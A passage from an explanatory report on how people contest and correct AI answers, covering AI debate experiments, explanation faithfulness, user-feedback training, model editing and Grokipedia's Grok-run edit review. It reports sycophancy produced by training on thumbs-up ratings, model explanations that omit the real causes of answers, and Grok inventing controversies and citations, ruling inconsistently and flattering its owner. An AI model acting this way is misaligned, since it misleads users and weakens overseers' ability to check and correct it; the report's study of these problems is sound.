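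Dejl and colleagues tested this on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and an oncologist helped set the right answers. For one patient, ArgEval ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high. They adjusted the scores of the arguments about that radiotherapy and reworded two descriptions so that the system would detect when a tumour's location rules out surgery. Across all the patients, the share of correct recommendations rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

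The gain is large partly because the researchers chose a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy, and because the patients are combinations of the same five characteristics, so one mistake recurs many times. The repaired system also did no better than the underlying language model asked directly, which matched 87.8% as well. However, ArgEval used far less computing, and it gave the researchers something they could repair.

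Fact-checking has fewer shared rules than medicine. Establishing the date of the Boston video doesn't help someone asking about a fire in Glasgow, but a rule that unrated draft notes are weak evidence could help in many disputes. Changing that rule would be a correction, and a mistaken or malicious change would affect just as many disputes. Global changes therefore need stricter review than local ones.

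### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

An ArgLLM calculates its verdict with a formula that uses only its arguments and their scores. But the model writes an argument for each side because the program instructs it to, and the argument tree does not show why the model scored one argument 0.9 and another 0.4.

Explanations from ordinary assistants are less dependable. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that the reasoning a model writes out before answering can look like a valid derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives much the same reason as Erdal for doubting models' explanations, which is that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. A user may therefore refute every reason the model states without addressing what actually caused the answer.

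Still, the explanations contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models could predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests like this because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Someone disputing an answer does better to challenge a source, which anyone can check, than the assistant's account of its own thinking.

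### Two AIs before a human judge

Users can object only to flaws they notice. In *AI debate*, a second AI looks for flaws in the first AI's answer. The two AIs argue opposite sides, and a judge decides between them.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge first gave an opinion on a claim. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, or a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The judges could question the AIs before deciding again.

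The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, who abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Sceptical judges were 4.7 percentage points more accurate after debate than after a single adviser, but this difference could be due to chance.

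The comparison between debate and a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. The published breakdown implies that judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for the falsehood. At those rates, a single adviser would match debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time, and would do better than debate if it were right more often. Many assistants are right more often than that on ordinary questions, but disputes involve answers that somebody has already challenged, and those are probably wrong more often than most.

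Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only somewhat better than a coin toss. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining the judges' votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the case with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

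Replacing the human judge with an AI would be cheaper, but the results are inconsistent. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, more than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Whether people look at the evidence

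Breaking a verdict into parts is useful only if people inspect the parts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two-thirds of the participants also got a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

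Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, people clicked 10–28% of the time. Having the text one click away probably led more people to open it, but these participants were also being paid for a task that centered on judging an AI.

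Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many more errors people would have accepted without that access. Written explanations seemed to replace some reading. Among participants without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

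Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and many participants tried to guess how reliable each document was. Some took statistics as a sign of quality. Anyone trying to mislead a reader can add statistics, so a display of evidence should include the source of each piece.

### What an auditable verdict records

A challenger also needs to know which piece of evidence decided the matter. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial fact-checker, sold by their own company, that records this. It splits a claim into parts and asks AI models from different providers, called readers, closed questions about each part. It records each answer in a ledger with its reader, source and strength.

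A fixed rule then combines the answers, starting from even odds and limiting how far any one answer can move the result. Evidence with a shared origin counts only once. The ArgLLM formula lacks this safeguard, which would matter in a case like Boston, where Grok had probably copied its date from another AI's note. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. In normal use, the system's report lists the sources for each claim, the passages it relied on and any reading that a second reader did not confirm.

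Hobbs and Hinson tested the system on 29,320 claims, each with a document that either supported it or did not. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The system scored 79.51%, about the same as the best published single model at 79.45%. Keeping a full record did not lower accuracy, but it took more work because a slower third reader had to look at about four in five claims.

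The mix of errors did change. One of the readers, working alone, accepted 89.1% of the supported claims and caught 66.6% of the unsupported ones, while the full system accepted 81.9% and caught 77.2%. The full system let fewer unsupported claims through but wrongly rejected more supported ones, which would give more people good grounds for an appeal.

The ledger also exposed a questionable rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. It had wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims far outnumbered unsupported ones in the test, so those counts don't prove that the rule does harm, but they are a specific reason to challenge it. Outsiders can't take such a challenge very far, because the company keeps the code, prompts, thresholds and identities of the readers secret. They can check the published score, but they can't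 remove a disputed reading and run the verdict again.

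## From an error report to a changed answer

Examining a verdict piece by piece or arguing with the assistant usually changes the answer only for the person who does it. Correcting the answer for everyone normally depends on the company that runs the assistant. Someone there has to pick out the report from all the others, find the part of the system that caused the error, repair it and check the new answer.

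An error report counts as an appeal only if the company has to decide on it. Before using a company's form, people can check whether the company promises a reply, a deadline and reasons.

### What a thumbs-down does

A thumbs-down alone shows that somebody disliked a ChatGPT answer, but not whether a date was wrong, the tone was rude or the user had hoped for a different answer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for these ratings. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their total thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with other figures. It has also used the ratings to train models through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets several scores, called *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals are for whether an answer is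 correct and others for whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable was trained with an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

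OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the trial users liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

Approval is a poor guide to accuracy when many people hold the same false belief. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who ask about the Boston video already think it is old, and everyone rates an answer by whether it agrees with them. The true answer gets 40 thumbs-ups and the false one gets 60. Training on those ratings would reward the false answer, even though every user rated honestly and nobody organised a campaign.

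The ratings can still help a company find errors. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so an answer with many of them is worth checking against the evidence. But OpenAI's account describes no step in which someone decides whether a particular answer was true or replies to the person who rated it. (Its subject is model updates, so OpenAI may handle individual complaints in ways it doesn't cover.)

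### Finding the part that failed

A false answer can come from a web page, the search that found the page, the company's instructions or the model itself, and each of these needs a different fix.

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 errors that six chatbots made on multiple-choice questions about same-day news. In 38.8% of cases the search had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. The chatbot had overridden the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2% of cases, and had misread the right source in only 3.3%. All three models agreed on just 54.5% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but search problems were clearly the main cause.

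Sometimes an answer is wrong even though there is no false page to correct. A chatbot was asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which a BBC Hindi article gave as 7%. It answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12% for a different scope and period. The assistant needs to find the source that matches the question, or give both figures and explain the difference. Removing the English pages would be the wrong fix.

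The mistake can also be in the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in questions about real events and tested four of the chatbots on them. The chatbots answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly, but on the altered ones Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%. One altered question asked what share of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The 53% figure in the news came from a different organisation. A reviewer who saw only the answer "53%" might find the number in the news and reject the complaint. A useful error report therefore includes the exact question.

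To tell search errors from errors in the model, someone can ask the same question with web search switched off. If the false answer remains, the model probably learned it in training; otherwise, the search more likely caused it. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, switching search off lowered accuracy on American and Canadian news by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Outsiders can't always trace an error this way. The Gemini models cited sources with redirect links, which work when a person clicks on them but which the researchers' software could not resolve. Google can presumably see which pages its own system used, so it is in a much better position to diagnose the error than the person reporting it.

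### Repairing what the assistant reads

If a web page is wrong, its owner can correct it, but the assistant may keep using the old version until the correction reaches its search index, the stored record of pages that a search engine consults. The AI company can also block the page or rank it lower, which works faster and doesn't need the owner's cooperation.

Blocking a site doesn't remove its false claims from other sources. In March 2025, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, according to The Decoder. It then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

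Adding a true page may not correct every assistant, because they don't all use the same sources. The BBC restricts the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok 4 cited the BBC often, while three of the six chatbots cited it in less than 1% of their answers. BBC Verify's correction of the Boston video reached Grok, but it might have reached another assistant only through other outlets' coverage.

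A company can also quickly change the *system prompt*, the instructions it places before every conversation. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the old model, a process that took about 24 hours. The prompt change addressed the model's general manner. A company could also add a fact to the prompt, but it can't list every disputed fact there.

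An *output filter* checks a finished answer and can block or replace it. This can stop an assistant from repeating a specific falsehood. But it doesn't give the user the right answer, and it may miss the same falsehood in different words or block an answer that mentions the falsehood to debunk it.

A more promising option is to give the assistant a maintained collection of checked facts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tried this in the Stanford-led test of 15 models on PolitiFact ratings (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). They built a searchable collection of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, the system found the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model.

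The researchers scored the models by *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six PolitiFact ratings equal weight, so a model can't do well by getting only the common ratings right. Without search or summaries, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The best result with summaries was 0.90, up from 0.27, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. The average improvement across all models was 233%.

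Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models mainly had to recognise the right summary and repeat its verdict. The study is therefore good evidence that models will use a correction they are given, but weak evidence that they can judge new claims. They would presumably repeat a false entry just as readily, so someone has to review what goes into the collection.

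Ordinary web search gave some companies' models part of the same improvement. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, about four-fifths of the gain from the summaries. Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Models built for step-by-step reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard ones. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and search has improved since.

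### Changing a fact inside the model

When the error comes from the model itself, the company may have to change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Retraining a model from scratch to correct one fact is prohibitively expensive, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026) note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. *Fine-tuning*, which continues the training with new examples, is cheaper. *Model editing* changes only the weights that seem to store the fact.

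Many editing methods treat part of the model as a lookup table. When a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower, this part turns the name into a list of numbers called a *key*, written k. It multiplies the key by a grid of weights, W, to get another list, the *value*, which leads the model to say "Paris". To change the fact, the editor works out the value v that would produce the new answer, and adjusts the grid:

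new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column, and kᵀk is the key multiplied by itself, which gives a single number. When the model looks up k in the new grid, it gets Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

The same formula also gives the edit's side effects. If another subject has the key m, the edit changes its value by (v − Wk) × (kᵀm ÷ kᵀk). If the two keys are orthogonal, the ratio is zero and the other subject's value stays the same. If the ratio is 0.3, that value moves by 30% of the intended change. Over thousands of edits, these shifts add up.

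AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, tries to prevent this by allowing only changes that leave a sample of other keys unaffected. Suresh and Hariharan tested it by replacing thousands of facts in Llama3-8B, a small open model. The replacements were deliberately false, so a model that preferred them had almost certainly got them from the edits. These are the results, in per cent:

| Number of edits | New fact, original wording | New fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts intact |
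|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

After 2,000 edits, nearly all the edits were successful, but about a fifth of the neighbouring facts had become wrong. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so the scores near 50% after 5,000 edits are no better than guessing. The partial recovery at 10,000 is unexplained. By then the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had become worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. The method barely worked on two other small models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2.

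Comparing two answers is also an easier test for a model than writing one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited the right answers into a model and asked the questions in the ordinary way. Averaged over six methods, the edits fixed 38.5% of the model's wrong answers, while earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%. Many earlier tests had hidden mistakes by feeding the model the correct words as it answered and cutting off its reply at the length of the right answer. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%.

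An edited model is less likely to answer correctly when the question is reworded. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested three recent editing methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without those aids. The edited models gave exactly the right answer to 58.5–78.0% of questions in their original wording and 49.2–67.8% when reworded. A company that tested only the wording in the original complaint would overestimate how well the edit had worked.

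Gu and colleagues also tried reversing edits, which matters if a company accepts a complaint and later finds the complaint was wrong. They edited 1,000 right answers into the model, replaced them with false ones and then put the right ones back. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the right answer from a short list 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% after the right answers were restored.

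Newer methods do better, at least in their developers' own tests:

- *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two rival methods left a 7-billion-parameter model almost unable to do three basic language tasks after 100 edits. With ManiEdit, the model performed nearly as well as before after 500.
- *FisherEdit* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. It rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.
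- *ALOE* (2026) found that three older methods lost almost all their edits to two Llama models in long runs, while a fourth, GRACE, almost never recognised a reworded question.

A thousand edits is still a small number for a general assistant. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) drew 500,000 question-and-answer pairs from six months of changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. At that scale, looking facts up or training the model further could work better than editing it.

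For disputes about news, it therefore makes more sense to correct what the assistant reads than what the model has stored. A company can date an entry in a collection of checked facts, show it to the person who complained and delete it if it proves wrong. It can't easily do any of that with a change to the weights. But a model with high confidence in a false answer may ignore the entry, as DeepSeek-V3 often ignored real evidence in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

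### Checking the repair

After a repair, the company needs to test the original question, some rewordings and a few closely related facts. It also needs to ask each question more than once, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in five and its answers are independent. Without any repair, it would pass a single check 80% of the time and ten checks in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Its chance of passing every check would fall below 5% only with 14 or more checks.

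Full Fact, a charity, did something similar from outside the companies. In a test published in August 2026, it put viral claims to chatbots before and after publishing articles about them. The chatbots made 39 major errors, 33 before the articles were published and six after. In five of those six, a chatbot was still making a mistake that Full Fact had already written about. In the sixth, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was a mayor.

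The drop from 33 to six doesn't show that the articles fixed most of the errors. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked at each stage, so readers can't calculate an error rate for either stage.

The same article seems to have helped some chatbots more than others. Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all mistook a fake photograph of Iranians forming a human chain around a power plant for a real one. Only Grok was on the later list for that picture. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models had also accepted an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, but only the two Gemini models were on the later list for that image. Checking one assistant therefore doesn't show whether a published correction has reached the others.

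Corrections can also go out of date. During Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questioning, some chatbots presented old information as current after a policy or figure had changed. A company that stored a correct figure in March could be giving people a wrong one by June, so it needs to recheck its corrections even if nobody complains again.

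## When an AI judges complaints about its own text: Grokipedia

People who report an error to an AI company may never get a decision. But Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, lets readers suggest changes to its articles. Grok, the AI that wrote the articles, approves or rejects each suggestion and gives its reasons.

Elon Musk created Grokipedia as a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal. It opened with about 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia, and had over 6 million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They refer to a count that found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

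A suggestion to Grokipedia is an appeal, and if it succeeds, it is also a correction. But the reader doesn't get an independent review, because Grok both writes the articles and judges the complaints.

### How Grok decides on a suggestion

Hart, in *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, describes how the form works, and DiResta and Robertson describe the stages of review:

1. The reader highlights a passage and clicks "Suggest Edit". According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, only registered members can do this.
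2. The reader summarises the change and can add new wording and links to sources.
3. The suggestion is marked "in review" until Grok approves or rejects it and writes an explanation.
4. If Grok approves the suggestion, it edits the article and the status changes to "implemented".

Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. When Hart tried the system, the log was a small pop-up that readers could not sort or search, and it did not show where Grok had changed the text.

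In the first few months, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, but some corrections took much longer. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that her entry falsely linked her to Twitter's handling of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grok fixed the errors about two weeks after she flagged them.

### How Wikipedia handles the same complaint

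Most Wikipedia edits need no approval. A contributor can rewrite a sentence immediately, and another can *revert* the change, restoring the old version. The page history shows who changed what and often why, and readers can compare any two versions. Editors who still disagree can present evidence on the article's public talk page and appeal to other editors. Volunteer administrators can block abusive accounts or protect a page so that only certain accounts can edit it.

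Wikipedia therefore mostly reviews changes after they appear. A false edit may stay up until somebody notices it, but almost a million people edit the site each year, and many of them could remove it. On Grokipedia, Grok has to approve a suggestion before it appears in the article. If Grok approves a false one, other readers can't undo it themselves and have to ask Grok to reverse its decision.

Wikipedia's rules can frustrate the subjects of its articles. Bill Adair, the journalism professor who created PolitiFact, thinks his Wikipedia article dwells on trivia and lacks criticism of his work. He writes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) that he has not tried to improve it because the site's conflict-of-interest policy bars people from editing their own biographies. He could still request changes on the article's talk page, but another editor would have to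 agree and make them.

The two sites also attract complaints about different things. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people made in Grokipedia's first four weeks. They compared 845 pages with at least two edits on each site. On Wikipedia, the pages that drew the largest shares of editors were mostly about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died. On Grokipedia, people concentrated on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin and long-running controversies such as climate change.

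That was a short and unusual period. The data contain only 104 suggestions from 4 to 13 November, possibly because xAI had restricted the feature or the system recorded suggestions late. But if the pattern persisted, errors about new events could remain on Grokipedia because few people were there to complain about them.

Hadad and colleagues also found that Grok was more likely to have rewritten a Wikipedia article, rather than copied it unchanged, when the article's editors had recently reverted one another more often. Readers can look up those disputes on Wikipedia and see what each side said, but Grokipedia shows them only the finished article.

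### Proving that something never happened

In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage reports that Grokipedia got his career right but invented controversies about him and cited articles that did not exist. He says it also claimed that the *Washington Examiner* had demanded that he retract some of his coverage, when he had asked the *Examiner* to retract claims about him.

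*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes a test of whether Grok would correct the article. The reader who offered to run it, under the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, was an experienced Wikipedia editor who had already made over 100 suggestions on Grokipedia.

Belmont first gave Grok a link to Savage's blog post about the errors and asked it to confirm his account and make any necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request. Its stated reasons were that she had not proposed specific changes, that the post came from the subject of the article, who might have a motive to remove criticism, and that the corrections needed independent sources.

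Savage thought this was reasonable as a general policy, but it made an invented event very hard to remove. A reader can cite a history book to correct the date of a battle. But newspapers don't report that a particular article was never written, so a reader would struggle to find a source showing that it doesn't exist.

Savage then noticed that one of the inventions contained an impossible date. Grokipedia said that on 4 August 2020 a *National Review* writer had accused him of quoting selectively, in his 30 July article, from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. That agreement did not exist until 19 August. Belmont tried again, this time objecting only to that accusation and adding a Justice Department press release about the plea. Grok agreed to delete the passage.

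Grok also reversed its assessment of the blog post. It first treated the post as unreliable because Savage had written it, but in the second decision it called the post "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article". The press release was a good reason to trust Savage more, but his authorship had not changed.

Savage continued on his own and eventually persuaded Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims, but this took an experienced volunteer, a lucky error in the dates and several attempts. Under a fairer rule, Grok would remove a damaging claim if it couldn't find the cited source, without asking the person to prove that nothing happened. This would sometimes delete a true claim whose source is offline, but someone could restore it by supplying the source.

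### What the acceptance rates measure

Grok both suggests changes to Grokipedia and judges them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed edits from October 2025 to January 2026 and found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and two-thirds of its own, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok's suggestions surged in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. At those rates, Grok would have both made and accepted about half of all suggestions (0.75 × 0.67).

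DiResta and Robertson found a higher approval rate in a different sample. They typed the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles into its search box and collected the popular pages it suggested. Of these pages, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. Suggestions labelled as factual updates made up 97% of that total, and Grok had approved 76.5% of them before decisions stopped in April 2026.

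The higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that Grok had become more lenient. The Tow Center's 70% covers only people's suggestions, whereas the 76.5% appears to include Grok's own. The second sample also covers a longer period, overrepresents popular pages and leaves out the few suggestions with other labels. Some accepted suggestions had been relabelled as rejected in Grokipedia's log by the time DiResta and Robertson collected their data, so the true rate may be higher than 76.5%.

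Grok's share of the suggestions differs for similar reasons. It was 57.8% in DiResta and Robertson's sample, which includes months when Grok submitted fewer suggestions or none.

In DiResta and Robertson's sample, thirteen users made 42.6% of all human requests, or nearly 40,000, and the busiest made over 8,000. More than half of the contributors made only one request. The acceptance rate for human requests may therefore largely reflect how well a few regulars have learned what Grok accepts. Someone trying to correct their own biography for the first time could have a much lower chance of success.

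None of these figures shows how often Grok decided correctly. A reviewer that approved every suggestion would have an acceptance rate of 100%, even if some were false. The label "factual update" doesn't show that a suggestion was correct either, because a false one can have the same label. To measure accuracy, people would have to check a sample of the decisions against evidence, as Renault and colleagues did with Grok's fact-checks on X.

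### The breakdown in 2026

Grokipedia's public record began to fail before the decisions stopped. The Tow Center collected its data from the site's live feed of edits. An archived copy from 12 January 2026 shows the feed working, but a copy from 5 March shows only an error page.

Grokipedia seems to have gone through a mass rewrite on 14 March. The log tied each suggestion to the exact text the reader had highlighted. When the rewrite changed that text, the software could no longer find it and relabelled some accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found".

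The Tow Center's copy of the log for the article on the actress Prunella Scales lists ten suggestions from launch week as approved. The live site later listed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to include their content. Readers who checked the log would think that Grok had rejected changes it had apparently made. DiResta and Robertson could detect this only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy.

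In stages between March and mid-April, Grok's automated systems stopped suggesting edits. Around 24 April, Grok also stopped deciding on suggestions. On the page about ChatGPT, it approved 12 suggestions from that day but none of the later ones. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision on the pages that DiResta and Robertson examined.

Many of those suggestions may have been waiting since before the halt. People submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week after April, or only about 3,000 by August. If both figures cover the same pages, Grok was already leaving thousands undecided before the halt while it approved others within minutes.

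To test whether Grok was just avoiding sensitive subjects, DiResta and Robertson submitted a plain, well-documented fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Their request joined the queue behind other people's requests to add the same fact. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text, so the whole encyclopedia appeared to have stopped changing.

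xAI did not announce the halt. One frequent contributor said that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but could not give him an update. DiResta did not ask the company for comment, because it had answered her last three emails with poop emojis, she said in an interview, *Grokipedia’s Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026). Grok itself told someone on X that edits had stopped, but DiResta wondered whether it was only repeating her article.

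Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site CHIP Online, reported on 30 September that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. It is unclear whether Grok has decided on the 13,002 suggestions or whether xAI has repaired the log. For about five months, people whose biographies were false had no working way to appeal, while readers and other AI systems could still use the articles.

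### What an AI reviewer does well

Grok can handle far more complaints than a small staff could. In DiResta and Robertson's sample, it made more than 200,000 decisions in about six months. An AI can consider every complaint at little cost, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers choose what to work on, and a complaint about an obscure person may not interest any of them.

It can also explain every decision. Grok first refused Belmont's request, telling her that it was too broad and needed independent evidence, and her narrower request succeeded. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button gets no such explanation. The explanation may not give the real cause of the decision, as Grok's two opinions of Savage's blog post suggest, but it gives the person something specific to answer.

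Hart found that Grok had also rejected some obvious abuse, such as repeated requests to understate the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

### Why the writer makes a poor reviewer

A second check is most useful when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose 10% of the claims in an article are false. A reviewer who misses one in ten of these would leave 1% of the article's claims false. A reviewer who shares the writer's false beliefs might miss eight in ten, which would leave 8% false.

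Grokipedia labels articles "fact-checked by Grok" and shows how long ago Grok checked them. Errors in these articles offer some evidence of how much such a check can miss. Adair found 32 errors in the labelled article about him, including an award he had never won. A separate article, also labelled as checked, confused him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. In 2025 PolitiFact reviewed a sample of articles and found that where they differed from Wikipedia, the new text had no references, had citations that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated.

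These articles were not a random sample, so they don't give Grokipedia's overall error rate. But Adair knows his own life well enough to recognise the mistakes, and Grok's check had left them in place.

The same problem could affect complaints about political slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on the two encyclopedias in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

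Biographies of more conservative politicians sounded more conservative on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies also sounded further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, so the difference did not simply favour Republicans. This comparison can't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral. But if Grok rates its own style as neutral, it will probably reject a complaint that the style is slanted.

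Disputes about sources have a similar weakness. DiResta said in the interview with Klonick and colleagues that Grokipedia sometimes cites Infowars, a site known for conspiracy theories. A reader can object that Infowars is unreliable, but the system that cited it also judges the objection.

A model might also favour its own text over better text from someone else. The Tow Center's figures show no obvious favouritism, since Grok accepted its own suggestions slightly less often than people's. Grok once proposed adding a dispute between Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a Fox News host to her article, then rejected the suggestion on the grounds that the dispute was a minor personal conflict.

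However, equal acceptance rates would be fair only if the suggestions were equally good, and nobody has measured whether they were. Some of Grok's were plainly bad. According to CJR, on 31 January 2026 it proposed adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The files released the day before mentioned him several times.

The acceptance rates also count additions and corrections together. Grok can accept a suggestion that SpaceX has gone public without removing anything it wrote, but Savage was asking it to delete its own claims. A better test of favouritism would give a model the same two passages many times, one true and one false, and vary only which one it had written.

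A model can be harder to correct because of its own earlier text, especially if that text is detailed, as in Huang and Zhang's experiment. Grokipedia's articles are very detailed. Its article about Adair's career has 5,600 words, compared with 700 on Wikipedia. Having the reader highlight a single passage may reduce this effect, but a reviewer that didn't write the article would be a stronger safeguard.

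Grok's decisions can also depend on how a request is worded. A user asked Grok to verify a statement in Musk's biography linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok said this was unnecessary. Hart reports that Grok then accepted a similar request that was worded differently, and added the kind of information it had just called unnecessary.

This makes repeated attempts worthwhile for both honest and dishonest people. Suppose Grok has a 10% chance of accepting a false suggestion each time and its decisions are independent. Someone who submits the suggestion ten times in different words has a 65% chance of getting it accepted at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Grok also gives reasons for each refusal, which can help the person write a more convincing version. Grok could prevent much of this by treating a reworded suggestion as the same case and asking for new evidence before deciding again.

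DiResta argues for using AI in encyclopedias while keeping people actively involved. Human editors have biases too, but they don't all stop working on the same day. Adair also thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grok's ability to find details in obscure online sources. In such a system, an AI could search for evidence and draft changes, and people who had not written the disputed text would decide whether to accept them.

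## Crowd notes and the search for agreement across viewpoints

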